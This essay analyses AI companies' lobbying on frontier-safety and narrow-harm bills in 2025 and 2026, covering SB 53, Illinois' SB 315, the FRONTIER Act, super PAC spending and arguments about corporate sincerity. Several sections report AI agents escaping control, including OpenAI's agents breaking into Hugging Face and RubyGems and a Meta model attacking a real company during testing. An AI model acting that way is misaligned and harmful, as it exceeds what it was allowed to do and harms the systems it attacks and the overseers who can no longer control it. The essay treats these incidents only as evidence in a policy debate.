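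FOSTA-SESTA is a poor model for the larger split between narrow harm bills and frontier bills. The Internet Association opposed a bill and then supported an amended version of it, rather than backing one bill in the hope of stopping a different one. Its members could also bargain over their Section 230 immunity. AI developers may have less to offer, because Section 230 covers other people's posts and a chatbot generates its own answers.

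The app-store laws affect AI more directly because chatbots are also apps. OpenAI needs to know which users are children, and AB 1043 will help by making phones and computers send apps an age signal. Legislators dropped websites from AB 1856, so the signal will not cover people who open ChatGPT in a browser, and OpenAI will still need its own methods to identify children there. Google has interests on both sides because it runs an app store and also offers a chatbot that could use the signals.

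An app store can ask for a customer's age without knowing how an app works, but neither it nor most businesses that buy access to a model can test whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. Where Illinois requires an outside auditor, the developer must still give the auditor access to its records and staff. A developer that dislikes a frontier bill would therefore struggle to shift the work of complying to another company.

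## Company lobbying on frontier bills and where developers disagree

A developer that can't pass the work of complying with a frontier law to another company has to defeat the bill, soften it or accept it. OpenAI has tried all three. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, then supported Illinois' SB 315 in 2026, although that law goes further than SB 53. Anthropic supported both SB 53 and SB 315. TechNet, a trade association that includes both companies, objected to the most far-reaching part of the Illinois bill.

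### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audits

Andreessen Horowitz joined OpenAI in opposing SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic endorsed its milder successor, SB 53, in early September 2025. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to ZDNet Korea's *앤트로픽, 캘리포니아 AI 규제 법안 지지…"투명성 강화 신호탄"*, which cites NBC News. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The bill already had overwhelming support in both chambers, so the endorsement probably changed few votes. It could have mattered more to Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 despite similar support in the legislature.

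Trade groups argued that SB 53 would drive investment and jobs out of California. The bill became law, but Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that pressure from the tech industry weakened it and that legislators traded away provisions on safety and liability.

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker under industry pressure after the legislature passed it. Rebecca Kern, a correspondent at The Capitol Forum, said Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois bills before they passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A company can help shape a bill to improve it or to limit the damage, so her account doesn't show that either company wanted the RAISE Act.

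OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are clearer in Illinois. Both supported SB 315 throughout its passage, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee in April that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could lead with "aligned frameworks" that set a direction for the whole country.

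The main dispute over the Illinois bill was its yearly outside audit. TechNet's Ninia Linero told legislators in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards or certifications. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, kept the audit because legislators had found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could carry it out. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

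Anthropic asked for changes even though it supported the bill. Late amendments addressed concerns from the company, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, an advocacy group. They clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit had to cover and how auditors should protect proprietary information. Legislators also moved the bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that it gave private citizens no right to sue. That limit on liability matters to developers because one catastrophe could produce thousands of lawsuits, but it isn't clear who requested it.

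Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, also pointed out that the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it, and pass the audit while releasing a risky model. Wisor still called the law a huge step forward, but he wanted outsiders to evaluate the models and judge when they were ready for release.

A Massachusetts Senate proposal comes closer to what he wanted. It would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal divided the companies, which had agreed on Illinois. Anthropic presumably supported it, given its earlier positions. If each evaluation cost $5 million including support staff, like the invented Illinois audit in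 the Duo and Solo example, three a year would cost $15 million.

California approached audits differently in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to set rules on the qualifications and independence of organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering the audits the law covers. From 2029, auditors must also meet independence standards and keep their records for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's summary.

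Both laws mostly regulate auditors, so they would affect developers mainly through the price and quality of audits. They also begin to supply the standards that TechNet found missing in Illinois. An association that objected mainly to the lack of standards should have welcomed the laws, while one that wanted to avoid audits would have had reason to resist them. Individual companies' positions on these two bills are harder to establish than their positions on SB 315.

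The table lists the best-documented positions. An empty cell means only that the table records no position, not that the company was silent. The "apparently silent" column refers only to the FRONTIER Act.

| Company or association | Endorsed | Supported in part or on conditions | Apparently silent | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 315; a stronger SB 53 (August 2026) | FRONTIER Act: audits, but not the whole bill | | SB 1047; SB 53 before it passed; probably the Massachusetts proposal |
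| Anthropic | SB 53; SB 315 | Federal preemption, if the federal law is rigorous | FRONTIER Act, though it drafted its own bill | |
| Google | | | FRONTIER Act | Probably the Massachusetts proposal |
| Meta, Microsoft, xAI | | | FRONTIER Act | |
| Andreessen Horowitz | | | | SB 1047 |
| TechNet | | | | The audit requirement in SB 315 |
| CCIA | | Audits, once standards exist | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law |

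### Letters, amendments and trade associations

Writing a letter is the easiest way to oppose a bill, and companies can keep doing it after the legislature has voted. The CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a hearing in March 2026, then asked Governor Ned Lamont in May to veto it because it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed the bill anyway, Broadband Breakfast reported. A veto request has to persuade only the governor, so it can be worth sending even if it is unlikely to succeed.

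Amendments can achieve more than letters, and they attract less attention. The public can see what changed between two versions of a bill but often can't find out who asked for the changes. Requests for amendments also make it hard to tell supporters from opponents. Anthropic wanted clearer audit rules in a bill it supported, but a company hoping to make the audits useless might have started with the same request. The wording of a proposed change therefore matters more than the fact that a company asked for one.

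A trade association can oppose a bill that some of its members support or say nothing about. TechNet may have objected to the Illinois audit because other members disliked it, or OpenAI and Anthropic may have let TechNet argue for a weaker bill while they took credit for supporting a strong one. A member that disagrees with its association's position can complain, as Meta did to the CCIA over the app-store bills. There is no sign that either developer did so in Illinois.

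Association leaders also speak more moderately in some settings than in others. At the December 2026 panel on federal preemption, Matt Schruers of the CCIA did not reject AI audits, but said legislators first had to define what an audit would measure, Keith reported. He suggested building on the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Auditors do need something to measure against, but international standards can take years to agree, so this condition could delay audits for a long time.

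### Super PACs and whose money they spent

Election money influences legislators before they consider a bill. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes restrictive state AI laws, started in August 2025 and wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First began a few months later to counter it and supports stricter regulation. Most of the large donations on record came from individuals, although press reports often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic.

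| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors' own gifts | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal gift from OpenAI's president and his wife | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Dario Amodei | Personal gift from Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million |
| Anthropic | Company money | A nonprofit associated with Public First | Millions of dollars, barred from use in elections |

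*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites election filings for the Andreessen and Horowitz figures. Reuters attributed the same $50 million total to the two founders and their firm together, so some of it may have been the firm's money. The two Anthropic entries come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Anthropic's condition keeps its own money out of election campaigns, but the company can still help pay for them indirectly. Suppose the nonprofit planned to spend $5 million on policy work and $5 million on elections, all from other donors. If Anthropic then gave $5 million for policy work only, the nonprofit could move the other donors' policy money to elections and spend $10 million there. The condition therefore limits Anthropic's influence on elections much less than it limits what the company directly pays for.

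Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. An independent tracker cited by Stan found only $79 million of spending by AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups' own totals probably include other costs, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. On any count, AI groups spent much less in the election than the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent $166 million, or Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

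### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him before the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Using federal records, Sledge put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures. That total was more than two-fifths of what they spent on all primaries that year.

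Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters hardly rejected regulating AI. Leading the Future's attack on Bores makes more sense as a warning to legislators elsewhere, who could now expect millions of dollars of hostile advertising if they sponsored a frontier bill.

The campaign also created trouble for its backers. It mobilised people who worry about AI safety, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned plans to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, though Brockman, the company's president, was still one of the largest donors.

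Leading the Future became more careful after June. It spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge, writing a few days before the vote, calculated that 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The network's biggest exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent over $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

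NDTV Profit reported, with two races still undecided, that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, compared with ten of the 17 backed by Public First. These success rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved. If 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without help, and the other eight each had a 40% chance, about 41 would be expected to win even if the spending made no difference.

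Two of Public First's winning candidates had already written major state AI laws, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Some of the winners backed by Leading the Future may disappoint the network. Byron Donalds, the candidate for governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

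Money may still buy enough access to block a bill. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, noted that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". With at least 56 seats, Democrats will need as many as four Republicans to pass a frontier bill if the opposition resists it. But those Republicans will know that two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

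### Anthropic's conviction and its interests

AI companies disagree about frontier rules. OpenAI and the trade associations fought SB 53, but Anthropic endorsed it, supported a stricter bill in Illinois and paid a group that campaigns for regulation. Amodei had also publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

Anthropic may simply believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to CNA's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. This put it at odds with President Trump, whose support it needed to pass any federal legislation. Earlier that year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government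 had put it on a national security blacklist. That dispute concerned a different issue, but it suggests that Anthropic will sometimes accept serious consequences for a policy it believes in.

Anthropic may instead be supporting rules it already meets. SB 53 gave legal force to precautions that OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised voluntarily. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told NBC that frontier companies had made many such promises and hadn't kept them properly. If Anthropic had kept its own promises better than its competitors, it would have to change less than they would to comply with the law.

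But that advantage is probably small. In the earlier invented example, an existing safety programme saved a developer $5 million a year under SB 53. That is only 1% of revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold, and much less for one the size of OpenAI or Google. Unlike the regulation in Kennard's model, a mostly fixed cost also wouldn't force competitors to raise prices. And SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, which a company trying to burden its rivals would probably not want.

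A good reputation could be worth more. Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety, and supporting safety laws makes that claim more credible to businesses and regulators. It was also preparing to go public when it published its June proposals. Investors might value a reputation for caution, but they might equally worry about its requests for more regulation. The company could still be acting from conviction, because people who believe in safety could have chosen to build a business around it.

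Anthropic's draft federal bill complicates both readings. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had quietly shown it to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models and report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

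The draft would also override certain state laws, including some of California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Washington had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, so the company had a direct interest in that restriction. It could also believe on principle that officials should have to go to court to shut down a product, especially after a government had blacklisted the company.

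Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. The draft would let states keep their child protection laws, whistleblower laws and common law on liability. He also promised to revise the preemption language. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it, and that this one was not a very strong standard.

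The criticism has some merit, because a company usually gets no more than it proposes in its first draft. But Anthropic had not reversed its position on preemption, since it had said when it endorsed SB 53 that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. The draft suggests that it would accept the loss of state laws in exchange for a weaker federal law than its public statements implied, perhaps because it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger.

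### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI's position in 2025 was somewhat vaguer than later accounts suggest. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the proposed moratorium reflected how seriously Congress was taking AI. He supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" and said OpenAI would take direction from Congress. Forlini fairly reads this as a strong suggestion that the company favoured the moratorium, but Lehane did not endorse it. By September 2026 he was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements.

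| Date | Events around OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | The House passes the moratorium and the Senate removes it | In posts and letters that year, favours a national approach over state laws |
| August to December 2025 | California and New York enact frontier laws | Opposes SB 53 and warns of a patchwork |
| April and May 2026 | Illinois considers a third law, with audits | Testifies for aligned state laws and supports SB 315 |
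| June and July 2026 | Bores loses; employees protest over Brockman's gift; OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Calls the state laws a route to a national standard |
| August 2026 | The company deals with the aftermath of the break-in | Asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| From September 2026 | The midterm campaign enters its last two months | Calls for mandatory national rules and backs the FRONTIER Act's audits |

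By the time Niedermeyer testified in April 2026, the moratorium had failed and OpenAI already had to obey SB 53, with New York's law due to follow in 2027. A third law would add fairly little work if it followed the same model, but could add a lot if it didn't. Illinois legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois made up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer could hardly avoid their rules. In July, Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states would agree on a standard before Congress did. He was still asking for one national rulebook, but he now expected it to start from state laws.

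This explains OpenAI's support for aligned state laws better than its support for the Illinois audit, which neither California nor New York required in the same form. OpenAI could have backed the rest of the bill and left TechNet to oppose the audit. It may have come to believe in outside checks, or decided that an audit of its own framework would be a small burden. It had already accepted child safety audits in its January agreement with Common Sense Media.

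The Hugging Face incident can't have caused the change in Illinois, because it happened in July, after the legislature had passed SB 315. It does help explain why OpenAI then asked for a stronger SB 53, a request Constantin links to the break-in by the company's own models. OpenAI had learned something about the danger from the incident and also badly needed to look responsible, and the dates fit both motives equally well.

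Public opinion of AI worsened gradually, so it is harder to place in the sequence. Concern grew throughout 2026, alongside local campaigns against data centres, and a company could see the trend well before the exit polls. OpenAI also faced internal pressure. On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A developer that depends on a small number of skilled researchers can't easily ignore such a letter.

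OpenAI says it changed its mind about some bills after AI capabilities jumped. Its leaders may well have changed their minds, but outsiders can't tell when. The sequence of events therefore supports a two-step account, in which OpenAI first adapted to laws it expected to face anyway, then asked for stricter ones once the risks, the publicity and perhaps its beliefs had changed.

### Where companies stood on the FRONTIER Act

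OpenAI has gone further on the FRONTIER Act than the other large developers, but it hasn't endorsed the bill. At a roundtable with legislators in Washington, Lehane backed the bill's requirement that an independent organisation judge whether a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A spokesperson confirmed that the company did not support the whole bill. OpenAI could therefore take credit for supporting audits without saying whether it accepted the government's power to suspend a model or the clause overriding state laws.

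Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI don't appear to have taken a public position on the bill. Representative Liccardo said that large developers supported audits, but he didn't name them. In July, Microsoft joined Nvidia, Hugging Face and others in an alliance that promised to build and share open tools for responsible AI. In late September, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed an approach that favoured self-regulation. Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the resulting White House accord, which commits them to internal controls and outside auditors but can't be enforced in court.

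OpenAI signed the accord less than three weeks after calling for mandatory rules. The two are consistent, since voluntary audits could begin at once while Congress takes years to require them. The accord may also let companies that have said nothing about the FRONTIER Act support audits in general while avoiding any particular law on them. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably wouldn't take strong enough measures "without the government stepping in".

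Kern expects less industry resistance to a federal bill based on the New York and Illinois laws, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already helped to write those requirements. She also thinks Democrats could demand stronger safeguards in the next Congress than the ones they negotiated in this one. Representative Trahan's November outline already demands more, since it would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The outline would set a federal floor, which states could exceed, so the companies would keep the audits that OpenAI has supported but lose most of the uniformity that OpenAI, Anthropic and the CCIA have asked for. None of the three appears to have said publicly whether it would accept those terms.

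## The case that companies mean what they say

OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act's audits, but not the whole bill, could simply reflect an honest opinion that some of its rules are better than others. Companies that back deepfake bills and oppose frontier bills may be equally honest. The argument for believing them has three premises:

1. Sexual deepfakes and chatbot harm to minors have identifiable victims, and hardly anyone disputes that someone wronged them.
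2. Legislators know a remedy that works reasonably well.
3. Frontier bills regulate disasters that have not happened, using tests that experts dispute.

If all three are true, a person can support the first kind of bill and oppose the second without contradiction, and explaining the split doesn't require a hidden motive.

### Known victims and uncertain disasters

The first two premises are strongest in cases like Elliston Berry's. Removing the fake nude of her from Snapchat would have helped her immediately, and platforms had already been removing material on request for years, so legislators didn't have to forecast anything.

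Chatbot harm fits the premises nearly as well. The defects alleged in the Florida lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy's suicide included failing to confirm users' ages and giving them no way to report problems, according to Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026). A company can fix both. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and said the companies owed users a duty because they had created the risk, could foresee the harm and could reduce it. But the case settled before an appeal, so her rulings set no precedent. California's legislators also spent two years disagreeing about the right rules for chatbots, so the remedy is less clear than it is for deepfakes.

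The third premise depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose a frontier law costs developers $100 million a year in total. If it lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $100 million of expected damage and breaks even. If it lowers the chance by a full point, its benefit is ten times its cost, but if it lowers the chance by only 0.01 points, its benefit is a tenth of its cost. Two people who care equally about preventing the disaster can therefore disagree about the law. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify either position, so a critic who calls the risk speculative still has to explain why the low figure is more likely than the high one.

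The tests in frontier bills are also open to dispute. Fortune (2024) reported that SB 1047's limit on releases depended on what counted as an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Courts can learn from past injuries when they judge a chatbot company, but they have no past AI catastrophes from which to learn what a careful frontier developer does. Vagueness alone is a weaker objection, because courts often decide what counts as reasonable care, and OpenAI accepted a duty to take "reasonable measures" in Adam's Law.

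### Critics of SB 1047 outside the large developers

It is easier to believe that companies are sincere in these views if people with less at stake share them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was the best-known academic critic of SB 1047. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) found it most alarming that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes. She called its threshold for covered models arbitrary and objected to holding developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. She also feared that the shutdown requirement would scare people away from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and so damage university research. Li said she was not against AI regulation and offered to help State Senator Scott Wiener write a better bill.

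Some of her objections were weak, though that doesn't show that they were insincere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the bill did not require developers to predict every use of a model. It covered only specific, severe harms and required "reasonable safeguards" against them, many of which companies had already promised voluntarily (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*). The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that amendments had limited key requirements to models the developer controlled, which addressed part of the complaint about open-source software. A bill about catastrophes also didn't need to cover deepfakes, because the same legislature was considering other bills that did.

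Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, told Fortune that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. Eight members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune.

Li had some commercial interest too, since her own AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune. Not all academics agreed with her, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, endorsed the bill in Fortune as "positive and reasonable". The critics' views therefore show that an informed person could oppose SB 1047 for reasons other than protecting a large developer, but not that most experts did.

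After the veto, Newsom asked Li to help lead a group working on new rules. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and SB 53 followed much of the report. Li's opposition to SB 1047 therefore gives little support to a company that also opposed SB 53.

### AI as a normal technology

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general argument against drastic rules for developers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they warn that drastic measures to control a superintelligent AI could make things worse. They recommend reducing uncertainty about AI and building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

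They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI's likely effects to those of electricity but expected them to take decades. He also called threats to humanity's existence a valid concern.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a government measure is more "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, if it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They opposed restricting AI models, arguing that it would not work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which governments can control, but AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the best models within months. To reduce the risk of biological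 attacks, they preferred screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

The table applies their three criteria to three of the laws and bills discussed earlier.

| Criterion | TAKE IT DOWN Act: platforms | SB 1047 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts before harm occurs | No; a victim's request starts the duty | Yes | Yes |
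| Burdens people not directly responsible | Yes; platforms must remove what others posted | Yes if a user misuses the model; no if the developer loses control of it | The same, but lightly, because developers can still release their models |
| Bypasses normal lawmaking | No | No | No |

By these criteria, SB 1047 needed more justification than the other two bills, mainly because it could stop a release. SB 315 needs much less. Kapoor and Narayanan also named transparency and auditing as areas where they agreed with people who don't see AI as a normal technology. Their argument could therefore support a company that opposed SB 1047, but hardly one that opposed SB 53 or the Illinois audits.

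Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved closer to supporters of frontier bills. In September, they acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Their earlier essay had pointed out that defenders had already adapted to software far better than people at finding security flaws, but they now thought AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible and wanted urgent action.

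These changes weaken the case against frontier bills, which regulate what developers do before anyone else can use a model. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how they govern themselves. But they still reject the assumption that an agent outside its developer's control is inherently catastrophic, and would rather address specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

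### Developers' own warnings

A company that has publicly warned of catastrophe can't easily oppose a frontier bill by calling the danger imaginary. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI systems. The same month, he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might make humans more likely to lose control.

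Experts still disagree about that last risk. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but argues this will not produce a sudden leap in capability. Google, OpenAI or Anthropic could cite such work to explain becoming less worried, but would then have to say it had changed its mind.

The warnings do not refute the other half of the third premise, because a person can believe in a danger and still think a particular bill is the wrong remedy. Someone who fears AI-assisted biological attacks might prefer to regulate DNA suppliers. A developer might also fear that a rule binding only some companies would let less careful ones get ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that slowing AI development would probably be good if everyone could coordinate, but that development will continue if they can't. Anthropic nevertheless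 supported SB 53 and SB 315, which bind only developers who do business in particular states.

SB 1047 did not require developers to get the government's permission to release a model, so in that respect it demanded less than the licensing system Altman had suggested a year earlier. OpenAI could therefore hardly object that the bill interfered too much with developers, but it could consistently argue, as it did, that the rules should be federal. That explanation is less convincing for its opposition in 2025 to SB 53, which mostly required disclosure and was much less like a licensing system.

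Anthropic has less to explain, because its support for both state laws agrees with its warnings.

### Meta and the investors

The 2023 statements don't create the same problem for companies and investors who never made them. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each developer had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He said customers would avoid agents that ignored their instructions, and developers would be liable for any harm their systems caused. He also supported independent evaluators and said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

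A person with those views could sincerely oppose frontier bills without denying that AI is dangerous. The argument is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, and the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent harm that would cost far more. Meta's own safeguards have also failed. One of its models attacked a real company during a test in August, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. That month Zuckerberg had argued that any policy delaying American models, even by a month, could seriously damage the country's lead over foreign competitors. He too was objecting to the remedy, but his objection would apply to almost any rule that slowed a release, however well designed.

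Some of Meta's employees are more worried. They joined staff of other developers in asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Clark, though their signatures don't commit the company to anything.

In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further than Zuckerberg and dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to technology start-ups. Their firm's opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with what its founders said about AI.

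The firm's record on narrow harms fits the first premise less well. Johnston (2026) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm invested in a platform hosting thousands of deepfake models, 96% of which targeted identifiable women, and in companion apps linked to suicide. Johnston's organisation, The Midas Project, campaigns against such practices, and an investor does not necessarily approve of everything a company does. But on the sincere account, everyone recognises these harms as wrong. The firm also helped lead a coalition that opposed both of California's 2025 chatbot bills, so a general dislike of regulation explains its positions better than a preference for narrow laws.

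### What opponents say after the 2026 break-ins

Critics could more easily call harm from frontier models speculative in 2024 than they can now. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* said the Hugging Face break-in had turned "a theoretical governance debate into an operational one". That attack may not have been the first. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Li's objection to punishing developers for other people's misuse doesn't apply to cases like the Hugging Face attack, because nobody outside OpenAI had misused its models to carry it out.

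The attacks were far less severe than the disasters frontier bills aim to prevent. They make it harder to deny that developers can lose control of their agents, but they don't show how likely a mass-casualty event is. They therefore strengthen the case for incident reports and checks on internal testing more than the case for blocking releases.

Several critics accept that the incidents happened but dispute what they mean. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful label that treats software as if it were human and hides the important issues. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blames "self-serving hype" for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Many security specialists think OpenAI was simply careless. They may be right, but carelessness is a reason to require precautions and have somebody check them, as an audit law does.

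Two other articles still doubt the larger danger, though neither defends leaving AI developers alone. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, says AI's problems are multiplying but none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Two longtime critics of environmental doom-mongering take a similar view in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, though they admit they have no special expertise in AI. They see little evidence that agents act of their own volition. But they accept that software can do terrible damage without volition, and they want governments to respond with less sweeping measures.

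Opponents of new rules now appeal more to existing law. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the legal system for cyberattacks already worked well and mostly needed enforcement and some adaptation to AI, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). His view deserves attention because his company was the victim of the attack, but Hugging Face depends on open-source developers, whom new rules might burden. Townhall argues that the law should punish actual harms and that policy should not be written around "speculative catastrophe".

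However, existing law leaves gaps. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that lawyers at an October panel said liability could be hard to establish when several parties had modified an open-source model, or when nobody had intended an agent's harmful action. A newspaper editorial reprinted as DT Next's *Product liability* also supports suing companies under current law, but suggests that states could go further by adopting strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it could not have known of the danger. The editorial cites executives' own warnings to support this idea.

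Some senators have argued for liability. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Josh Hawley telling a hearing on 30 September, "If you break it, you pay for it". The next day he and Chris Murphy announced a bill that could make companies civilly and criminally liable when AI agents they build or run hack something. A developer could object in good faith to the criminal part, because criminal law usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind. A developer that says liability makes frontier rules unnecessary would find it harder to justify opposing the civil part. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has meanwhile rewritten its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

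## Evidence that can tell the three motives apart

A company could sincerely support deepfake bills and oppose frontier bills, but that doesn't show that any particular company was sincere. A letter of support can't show which of the three motives a company had, because it would write much the same letter with any of them.

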